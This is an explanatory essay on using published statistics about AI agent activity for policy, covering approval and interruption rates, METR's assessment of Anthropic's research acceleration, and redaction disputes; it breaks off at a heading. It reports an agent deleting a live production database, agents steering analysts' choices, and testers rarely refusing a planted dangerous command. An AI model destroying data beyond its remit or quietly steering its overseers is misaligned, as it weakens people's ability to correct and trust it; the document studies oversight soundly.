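# Public statistics on AI agent activity as a guide to policy, and the criticisms of them

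## What agent activity statistics are and who wants them published

Agent activity statistics are published totals, shares or distributions that describe what deployed AI agents do and how people supervise them. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. A typical statistic is the number of actions agents took in a month, or the share of those actions that a person approved. AI companies have begun to release such figures voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for example, drew on almost a million actions by agents running on the company's Claude models. Some researchers and officials want regular reporting in place of occasional releases, and some want the law to require it. Others doubt that the figures can support the decisions people hope to base on them.

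Researchers usually count agent activity in tool calls. An agent makes a tool call when its model produces an instruction that makes a program run. What counts as an agent is less settled. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI's depends on whether a system accomplishes tasks independently for its user, and Anthropic's on whether a language model directs its own steps and tool use. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of agent products, included only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own and could change things in their environment. The Index would exclude a program that looks up one parcel and reports its location, even though the program uses a tool. The broad definition (any AI system with tools to act) is easier to apply, because a company can count an action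 wherever its records show that a tool ran.

### A refund request, counted

Suppose an online shop has an agent handle refund requests. The manager writes a standing instruction: check each claim, pay refunds of up to $50, and ask an employee before paying more. A customer then writes that an $80 kettle arrived cracked. The agent makes six tool calls:

1. It opens the order record.
2. It checks the carrier's delivery record.
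3. It looks up the customer's earlier refunds.
4. It pays $80 to the customer's card, once an employee has approved the payment.
5. It emails the customer to confirm.
6. It closes the request in the shop's system.

The three lookups take 40 seconds. The agent then waits 12 minutes for the employee, and the last three calls take another 20 seconds.

Supervision means that a person approves an action before it happens, or watches it happen and can step in. Only the payment was supervised, because nobody approved or watched the other five calls. The manager's standing instruction does not count as approval, because the manager never saw this request, and the customer takes part in the exchange but does not supervise it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver down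 to observer. The employee is an approver for the $80 refund, but for a $30 refund she is an observer only if she happens to be looking at the screen.

In this example, an eight-hour day has 200 requests, 150 small ones for $50 or less and 50 larger ones. Each request needs the same six calls, and the agent completes a small one in a single stretch of 60 seconds.

| Figure | The $80 request | The whole day |
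|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 6 | 1,200 |
| Turn duration (time the agent works before it stops, asks or is interrupted) | 40 and 20 seconds | 60 seconds (median) |
| Time between contacts with an employee | not applicable | 9.6 minutes (average) |
| Share of tool calls a person approved | 1 of 6 (17%) | 50 of 1,200 (4%) |
| Irreversible share, counting emails only | 1 of 6 (17%) | 200 of 1,200 (17%) |
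| Irreversible share, counting emails and payments | 2 of 6 (33%) | 400 of 1,200 (33%) |

The irreversible share doubles if the shop treats a card payment as final, which is debatable because the shop can always ask for its money back. The approved share varies even more, depending on whether it is measured by tool calls, requests or money, though all three percentages are correct for the same day. The employee approved 4% of the tool calls but was involved in 25% of the requests. If small refunds average $30 and large ones $120, the employee approved $6,000 of the $10,500 paid out, or 57%.

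The figures can also change while the AI stays the same. If the manager raises the limit to $100, and 40 of the 50 larger requests now fall under it, approvals drop from 50 to 10 and the approved share from 4.2% to 0.8%. If she switches on auto-approval, a setting that lets the agent act without asking permission for each step, the share drops to zero. Feng and colleagues make this point when they treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of.

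### Capability tests, incident reports and surveys

A capability test measures what a model can do under controlled conditions. A tester might give the shop's model a hundred invented refund claims and mark the answers. A high score would be a reason to raise the $50 limit, but it would not show what the limit currently is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a reason for collecting other data, since existing evidence consists mainly of capability tests, which may not reflect how much work AI has taken over. Test results and actual use can differ widely. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while Anthropic found that only about one turn in a thousand in its coding agent ran past 42 minutes. The two figures are not directly comparable,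 because METR's is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time that elapsed.

Incident reports record what went wrong, such as an agent refunding the same customer twice. SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that public incident databases pick up harms only once they are public, which favours dramatic cases such as the Replit coding agent that deleted a live production database. Smaller failures that firms discover internally rarely appear.

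Activity statistics could also supply the exposure denominator that incident reports lack, which is the amount of activity by which incidents are divided to give a rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sorts its records by how independently the agent worked. Of the 56 records in its main sample that it classes as "in the wild", 52 involve semi-autonomous or fully autonomous agents, and one involves an agent that needed approval for its actions. These counts don't show that approval prevents accidents, because agents that need approval may be rare, or their failures may seldom reach the public. Comparing the risks requires knowing how much activity each kind of agent accounts for, which nobody can work out from the incidents alone.

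Adoption surveys measure who uses AI. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. The refund shop would answer yes whether its limit was $50 or $5,000. Interviews reveal more about supervision. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) describes conversations with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. None of the organisations reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy, and many used checkpoints like the shop's for large refunds. The interviews don't show how often agents reach a checkpoint or how much they do between checkpoints.

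### Where the idea came from

The proposal to collect such information systematically comes from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. The paper was concerned that agents reduce human involvement, so consequential actions can follow one another before anyone notices. Some harms are also visible only across many cases. The paper's example is an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and makes the hiring decision. Bias would be hard to spot in any single hire and might become apparent only to someone who looked at how many companies use such agents.

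They assess three kinds of measure. An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output that shows other parties whether an agent is involved and, in some versions, which one. An identifier on the refund agent's request would show the shop's payment company that software had sent it. Real-time monitoring checks actions automatically as they happen, and could hold an unusually large refund until an employee confirms it. Monitoring doesn't require anyone to store the data, but activity logs keep a record of the agent's inputs and outputs, so that the shop can later trace a wrong refund to the instruction, lookup or approval that caused it.

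In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that summary statistics, a by-product of the scheme's identifiers, could inform governments and the public about how far agents operate in high-risk settings. Totals also intrude less on privacy than individual records do. As agents take over people's errands, information about an agent can reveal almost as much as information about its user, so Chan and colleagues recommend giving each recipient the least detail that serves a legitimate purpose. A regulator who needs only a total should not receive the records behind it. They acknowledge that the scheme works best where a company runs the agent on behalf of its users. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own hardware may escape the count. They present their measures as options that need more study and do not urge governments to adopt them immediately.

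### What developers still do not disclose

The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, shows how little of this information was public by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues searched public documents for 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. Eight of the 45 facts concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of the 240 entries for those facts (56%) are empty. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on testing by outsiders for 23.

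Twelve of the 30 agents either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users who hit a usage limit. A shop that rented one of these might be unable to fill in the table above. Counting agent activity from the outside is also hard, because 21 agents have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, and only seven publish stable technical identifiers that a website can verify. Six present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, so a site counting agent visits would record some of them as human.

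Responsibility for the data is also divided. Businesses can build their own agents with Breeze, a tool from the software company HubSpot. Breeze requires approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use the tool, and customers cannot inspect the underlying model. A reporting rule would have to specify whether HubSpot or its customers should count the agents' activity.

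An empty entry in the Index means that the researchers found no public information, and a company may test or monitor more than it publishes. The Index also describes products, so even a complete entry would not show how much work an agent does. An earlier edition covered 67 agents under looser criteria. One of its leaders reported in AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) that fewer than a fifth of the developers had published a formal safety policy and fewer than a tenth had reported any safety evaluation by outsiders. Because the criteria changed, comparing the two editions cannot establish a trend, but both suggest that developers disclose little about safety. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient.

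### The case for publication and the objections

Regularly published statistics could show that oversight is weakening before any harm appears. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the time that employees take to review and fix problems flagged by monitoring software, which would lengthen if problems were flagged faster than employees could review them. For safety policy, Chan, Padarath and colleagues ask AI companies and independent research organizations to track, with government support, how far AI has automated AI research and development. California officials go further. According to the Governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a report they released in November 2026 calls for transparency into that automation and for required standards in place of voluntary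 ones. For labor policy, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns robots and other AI in physical form, proposes that large deployers file standardized, periodic disclosures on deployment and its effects on their workforce. On liability, AI Frontiers lists the division of responsibility among users, developers and intermediaries as an open question, and Chan and colleagues argued in 2024 that identifiers and logs would help to answer it in a given case. Their argument supports keeping records on individual agents. It supports publishing totals only indirectly, because an insurer or a court might need the total amount of agent activity to calculate how often incidents occur.

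Several of the sharpest critics of existing figures want better ones. Pistillo and colleagues complain that the figures are too coarse, warning that company-wide shares can hide a line of research in which AI already leads every task. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* raises the concern that sporadic company disclosures arrive too late to act on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that the companies have proposed no thresholds at which a figure would trigger limits. Another objection is that firms may comply symbolically, meeting a rule in form without changing their conduct. This objection draws on Pistillo and colleagues' warning that human reviewers may rubber-stamp what agents propose, and on Anthropic's argument that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

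## Naming the decision a figure should inform, and who must see it

The lack of thresholds is a serious gap, because a statistic can help with a decision only if some value of it would change what someone does. The refund shop's approved share of 4% is accurate, but if the manager would keep the $50 limit whether the share was 4% or 40%, she gains nothing by calculating it. She would do better to choose the figure after naming the decision, the person who makes it, the action that person might take and the threshold at which they would take it.

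The shop's manager must decide whether to let the agent go on paying small refunds alone or have an employee approve every refund. Suppose each approval takes a dollar's worth of the employee's time, the average small refund is $30, and the employee would catch every claim that the shop should refuse. Checking would then save money if more than one small claim in 30 (3.3%) is bad. So the manager needs to know the share of bad claims among the refunds that nobody approved, which she could estimate by reviewing a sample. The approved share doesn't affect the calculation.

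Officials can follow the same steps, but they can rarely observe the danger directly. They have to decide how far to trust a figure that tends to rise and fall with it.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose a regulator worries that people at an AI company are losing track of what the company's own agents do. The regulator puts the probability that oversight has seriously eroded at 0.2. Ignoring the problem, if it exists, leads to a loss of 100, which could stand for $100 million. Stepping in costs 30 and prevents the loss. (All these numbers are invented.)

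With no further information, doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20 and stepping in has a certain loss of 30, so the regulator should do nothing. Stepping in is better once the probability of erosion passes 30/100, or 0.3. A figure has value only if it can raise the regulator's estimate of that probability above 0.3.

Now suppose the company reports how long its employees take to review problems flagged by monitoring software, and the regulator treats any value above a set limit as an alarm. The alarm sounds in 80% of cases where oversight has eroded and in 20% of cases where it has not. Out of 100 cases, oversight has eroded in 20, and the alarm sounds in 16 of those and in 16 of the other 80. An alarm is right half the time, which is enough to justify intervening. When no alarm sounds, the probability of erosion is 4 in 68, or 6%, so the regulator does nothing. The 32 interventions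 cost 960 and the four missed cases cost 400, an average of 13.6 per case.

| | No figure | 80% true alarms, 20% false | 60% true alarms, 40% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms in the 20 eroded cases | none | 16 | 12 |
| Alarms in the 80 healthy cases | none | 16 | 32 |
| Probability that an alarm is right | not applicable | 50% | 27% |
| Best response to an alarm | not applicable | step in | do nothing |
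| Expected loss per case | 20 | 13.6 | 20 |
| Value of the figure per case | not applicable | 6.4 | 0 |

The better figure is worth 6.4 per case, so the regulator should not spend more than that to obtain it. The weaker figure carries information but is worth nothing, because it doesn't change the regulator's decision. An alarm raises the probability of erosion from 20% to 27%, which is still below the 30% threshold. A regulator who acted on the weaker alarm would lose 21.2 per case on average, more than with no figure.

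The value of a figure also depends on the decision-maker. A regulator who began with a probability of 25% would gain 1.5 per case from the weaker figure, because an alarm would raise the probability to 33%. If stepping in cost only 10, the original regulator would step in without any figure, and the weaker figure would again not change the decision.

The alarm's value also depends on where the limit is set. A stricter limit might catch only 60% of eroded cases but raise false alarms in 5% of healthy ones. The expected loss would then fall to 12.8, so this alarm would be worth more than the one that catches 80%. To do this calculation with real figures, a regulator would need past cases from which to estimate both rates, and agent activity statistics are too new to supply many.

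### The argument for government measurement

The general case for collecting figures on AI is older than today's agents. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that governments manage the economy with inflation data and plan roads with traffic counts, but learn about AI mainly by convening experts, which is slow and haphazard. They proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems and to repeat the measurements, so that changes become visible. If offensive uses of AI in computer security were developing much faster than defensive ones, for instance, a government could shift funding towards defence. Without such capacity, they predicted, new systems would take officials by surprise and lead to hurried laws, and private companies would fund measurement that suited their own commercial interests. (Clark worked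 at Anthropic, one of the companies such a scheme would measure.)

Whittlestone and Clark also warned that their proposal could fail if a government set up a measurement body that had weak links to the rest of government and produced information not needed for any specific decision. They recommended starting with small pilots, each with a clear policy need and named officials who want the result. Yet their own list of pilots only pairs policy challenges with projects. For example, it suggests tracking the deployment of AI for economically relevant tasks to understand how AI may change jobs, but it does not identify a result that would lead an official to take any particular action.

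They could answer that nobody can set a sensible threshold before seeing normal values. That is a fair reason to collect a figure without a threshold for a year or two, but a weaker one for collecting it indefinitely. An agency could fix a date by which it will either set a threshold or stop collecting the figure.

Their proposal also relied on public evidence, such as commercial products, research papers and benchmark scores. They said they were not asking for access to companies' internal information. Much agent activity is visible only in that information, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that how much AI speeds up AI development is also visible only there.

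### Disclosure that people can use

Who needs to see a figure depends on who can act on it. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, studies "targeted transparency" laws, which make organisations publish standard facts for a specific policy purpose. The book argues that disclosure works when people can use the information in choices they already make, and when the organisation notices the changed choices and responds. Restaurants in Los Angeles County, for example, post hygiene grades in their windows, where diners see them as they decide where to eat. A restaurant with a C loses customers and has a reason to clean its kitchen. The US government's colour-coded terrorism alerts worked badly by comparison, because a citizen who saw the colour change had no obvious way to respond.

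A national total of tool calls would resemble the terrorism alerts, because a shop owner who read that agents had made 40% more tool calls this quarter would have no reason to change anything. But if she were choosing between two refund agents, she could use the share of bad refunds each one pays. Whittlestone and Clark suggest published rankings of this kind, modelled on the Energy Star label for efficient appliances. They also describe a case in which publicity alone led a company to improve its product. After a 2018 audit called Gender Shades showed that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, IBM updated its system to reduce the bias.

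Some decisions belong to governments alone, such as when to restrain AI development. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a government should do so before AI systems can automate AI research, and calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of computing hardware. If a government is the only user of these reports, the theory of targeted transparency gives little reason to publish them, and a confidential channel would be enough.

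### Publication, confidential reports and outside evaluators

Confidential reports are harder to check than published figures because outside researchers can't look for errors in them. Only the receiving agency's staff can, and they may lack the expertise. This is one reason to combine mandatory reporting with whistleblower protection, as *The Closing Window* does, since employees may be the only other people who know that a report is wrong.

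AI companies have begun to try an approach between the two. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them publish their evidence and conclusions. METR's staff now have access similar to an employee's.

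| Route | Who can act on it | Who can check it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Customers, workers, insurers, legislators, regulators | Any outside researcher, as far as the published detail allows | Trade secrets and details useful to attackers |
| Confidential report to government | The agency that receives it, within its legal powers | The agency's staff | Everyone else who might have acted or found a mistake |
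| Outside evaluator | Anyone who reads the published conclusions | The evaluator | Evidence the company redacts and questions it declines to open |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of the evaluator's route. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that the company's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the earlier pace,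 and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

METR could publish those conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers speed up. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

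How much the redactions matter depends on the decision. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3. Even 1.3 is an acceleration, so the public conclusion is enough for someone who would act on any acceleration, but not for someone who would act only on a doubling, because the true figure could be above or below 2.

Such a threshold may soon be needed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Whoever enforced that limit would need a measurement of the speed and access to the evidence behind it. Even full access might not be enough to determine the speed, since METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

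METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give stronger evidence that access helps. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's argument that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests.

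The August report raised a different problem, because its public version left out information that was in the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version put the acceleration of Anthropic's research at "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect that the threshold had been crossed.

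An evaluator in METR's position still depends on the company it assesses. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A regulator with legal powers to demand information would be less exposed to these pressures.

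The UK House of Commons business committee is trying to obtain the missing evidence. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. On December 4, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused, saying the material was commercially sensitive. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that even if there is a case for withholding the material from the public, the company can still share it with a committee in confidence. He asked for it by December 11.

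Byrne answers the objection about trade secrets, provided the committee can keep them confidential. He wants to judge the risks to the country and to constituents, but in his letter he names no decision that depends on the redacted pages. A Commons committee can question companies and recommend laws, but it cannot order a developer to slow down. The clearest use for the evidence would be to decide whether to recommend something like Amodei's speed limit.

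### False alarms and selective quotation

Critics of publication worry that people will quote whichever figure suits their argument, and there are several figures for Anthropic's acceleration. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores put it at 1.9 times the earlier rate, other reasonable assumptions gave 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. In informal polls described by Brinsa, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Anthropic had reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the company's figures were unaudited and came out days after it filed to go public.

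Campaigners for a pause could quote the 12 and opponents of regulation the 1.1, although the numbers measure different things. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without the company's models improving eight times as fast, but a headline has little room to explain this.

The best reply is that withholding regular figures lets the companies keep choosing what to release and when. The two versions of the August report show that the public wording can differ from the private estimate. A fixed reporting standard, such as the one that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed for figures from inside AI companies, would leave companies less room to choose, as would a threshold that officials announce before the figures arrive. Campaigners could still quote one end of a range, but opponents could point to the whole range and the definition behind it. Confidential reporting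 would avoid the public quarrel, but officials can quote selectively too, and outsiders could not correct them.

Publication could also make each false alarm more harmful, perhaps by prompting a hurried law. In the worked example, the better figure produces 16 false alarms in 100 cases and saves 640 in total, so the extra harm would have to exceed 40 per false alarm to outweigh the benefit. That is more than the 30 it costs to step in. Such harm is possible, and it would be a reason to send the figure to the regulator in confidence.

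A regulator can also reduce the loss from false alarms by inspecting before it steps in. Suppose an inspection adds 10 to the loss and always shows whether oversight has eroded. Inspecting after every alarm, and stepping in only where the inspection confirms the problem, lowers the expected loss per case from 13.6 to 12. If the regulator inspected every case without any figure, the expected loss would be 16.

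## Reading oversight figures for early warning

Nobody yet knows how often warnings based on real agent activity statistics would be right, so the case for using them rests on an argument about how oversight weakens. People begin by approving each of an agent's actions, then require approval for fewer once most turn out fine. With little left to approve, they watch less closely. Eventually they can no longer step in, because the agent finishes before they notice a problem or they no longer know the work well enough to recognise one. If oversight weakens in this order, a fall in approvals is a leading indicator, meaning that it occurs before the harm.

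A fall in the share of actions that people approve is a warning only if people then watch the agent less. Suppose the refund shop's manager switches on auto-approval in January, and by March the employee has stopped looking at the screen. In June, fraudsters discover that the agent accepts doctored photographs, and the shop pays 300 bad refunds before anyone notices. The share of refunds approved by the employee fell to zero five months before the loss. But it would also have fallen to zero if the employee had reviewed 20 refunds every afternoon and found the fraud within a day. Approvals, monitoring and losses therefore each need their own statistic.

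| Stage | Statistics that would register it | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| People approve less | Share of sessions on full auto-approval; share of tool calls a person approved | Approvals that people give without reading |
| People watch less | Interruptions per turn; human-involvement share (the fraction of actions in which a person appears to take some part) | People who watch and see no reason to act |
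| People can no longer step in | Share of deliberately planted errors that people catch; time from an error to its correction | Errors unlike the planted ones |

The stage that matters most, losing the ability to step in, is also the hardest to measure. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. According to the Social Science Research Council's notice for a talk about the primer, *The Limits of Human Oversight in the Age of AI Agents*, approval prompts and pause buttons work only when users can recognise a mistake and intervene before its consequences spread.

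Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems wears down the skills this requires. Their position paper applies earlier research on automation to agents, so it gives a reason to expect the loss but does not measure it. It also suggests that the stages can come in a different order. Someone who has lost the skill to spot errors may keep approving every action, so the approval figures would stay high while oversight weakened.

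### What Anthropic measured in February 2026

Anthropic's February study has figures for approving and watching. It uses two sources of data because each makes up for something the other lacks. One is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which thousands of customers use to run their own agents on Claude. These calls cover many kinds of work, but Anthropic cannot reliably link them into sessions, so it has to judge each one separately. The other is Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish but nearly all the work is programming.

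The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, changed much more, rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that it came not only from better models but also from users gaining trust and attempting more ambitious tasks.

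The longest turns then became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a rush of new users changed the mix of sessions, and that people returning from holiday moved from hobby projects to narrower work tasks. A warning set to trigger at 45 minutes would have gone off in January and probably stopped within weeks, with no known change in how well people were supervising.

Long turns can also contain little work. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from Jellyfish Research, examined Claude Code records from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. The median session lasted one minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes, including idle time. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. In 83% of the longest turns, people were active for at most 30% of the time. The same was true of 9% of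 ordinary turns. Part of that difference arises because a turn is defined as ending when the person next does something.

Anthropic found that new users used full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

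In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. That second figure was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Claude classified the tool calls and sometimes marked a person as involved when there was none, so Anthropic treats the human-involvement figures as upper bounds.

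In a sample of this size, the 0.8% of tool calls that were irreversible come to about 8,000, and the 27% with no apparent human involvement come to about 270,000. The percentages do not show how many calls are in both groups. That number would be the most useful one for early warning, and it could be anything from zero to 8,000.

### Monitoring or inattention

Auto-approval and interruptions rose together, and Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A new user who is asked to approve every step can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. If so, people approve fewer steps without watching less, and the sequence stops after its first stage.

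The averages also fit a less reassuring reading, in which the extra interruptions come from sessions that aren't on auto-approval. Suppose every session has the same number of turns, and that 20% of new users' sessions and 40% of experienced users' sessions run on auto-approval. If both groups interrupt 21% of turns in those sessions and 1% in the others, the overall rate rises from 5% to 9% because more sessions run on auto-approval. That would be strong evidence of monitoring. The overall rates would be the same if new users interrupted 5% of turns in every session, while experienced users interrupted 5% on auto-approval and about 12% in their other sessions. Experienced users would then be watching auto-approved sessions no more closely than new users do, while running twice as large a share of their sessions that way. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would show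 which case is closer to the truth.

People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to supervision. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

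The drop in human involvement from 87% to 67% is also ambiguous. It could mean that people supervise least where the work is hardest. But Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. These questions bring a person back even if nobody was watching, but only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

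Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives better evidence that experienced people keep control. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Experts delegated more, with each instruction setting off about 12 actions on average, compared with about five for novices. They also recovered from problems more often, reaching a verified success in 15% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 4% for novices. However, expertise here means knowledge of the task, not long experience with Claude Code. The follow-up also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. If work shifts to non-interactive use, the interruption rate could stay at 9% while covering a shrinking share of what agents do.

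A count of errors would help show which reading is correct. The count has to come from a check independent of the supervisor, such as a review of randomly chosen work, because an inattentive supervisor reports few errors.

| Approvals | Interruptions | Errors found by independent review | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Rise | Steady or fall | People have moved from approving to monitoring |
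| Fall | Rise | Rise | The work has become harder, or agents fail faster than people can correct them |
| Fall | Fall | Fall | The agents have improved |
| Fall | Fall | Rise | People are paying less attention |
| Steady | Fall | Rise | People are approving without checking |

The February figures for Claude Code's users match the first two rows, and without an error count nobody can choose between them.

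### Why interventions might fall

Anthropic has more evidence about its own employees. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and the success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that employees were granting more autonomy and getting better results.

Fewer interventions alone would not support that conclusion, as a simple model shows. Suppose an average session in August contained 10 errors, and that every intervention corrected one of them. (The error counts and catch rates are invented, but the interventions match Anthropic's.)

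| | Errors per session | Share people catch | Interventions | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 10 | 54% | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| December, better agent | 6.1 | 54% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| December, weaker attention | 10 | 33% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| December, some of both | 8 | 41% | 3.3 | 4.7 |

Interventions fall by the same amount in all three December cases, but the number of missed errors falls in one, rises in another and barely changes in the third. The doubled success rate means the agent probably improved, but it does not rule out the "some of both" case, in which the agent's improvement masks a decline in attention. That decline would become harmful if a later agent made rarer but more serious errors. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the average number of interventions covers sessions of every kind.

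Anthropic's employees have since had less time to oversee each hour of agents' work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. At that ratio, an employee who did nothing but watch agents could spend ten minutes on each hour of their work. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools that make agents' work easier to see, and by monitoring whole pipelines of agents. This fits Anthropic's account of a move towards monitoring, but it also means that people see more of the work through summaries.

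Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at the company come from agents waiting for human input. Agents there evidently still stop for people, but a company that wants faster work has a reason to remove some of those stops. Removing them would lower the number of interventions even if the agents had not improved.

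### Testing whether people can still step in

Activity records show only the interventions that happened, so testing whether people intervene when they should requires creating a situation that calls for it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so attention seems to wear off within hours or less, well before anyone could lose a skill.

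The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to protect, so people may do better on real projects. Anthropic published the result in support of replacing permission prompts with automated checks. Records of ordinary use suggest the same weakness, though less directly. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of these are probably for safe commands. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A single approval rate for prompts and plans would hide how much more closely people examine plans.

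An agent can also steer a decision that a person formally makes. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the agreement can't be explained by the agent happening to favour what the analysts already wanted. Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, since such choices often have more than one reasonable answer.

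The trial makes other figures less reassuring. In the June follow-up, Anthropic credited people with about 70% of planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of execution decisions (how to do it). An analyst who accepts the agent's recommendation might count as having made the decision, even though the analyst would probably have chosen differently if the agent had recommended something else.

### The rise in tools that take actions

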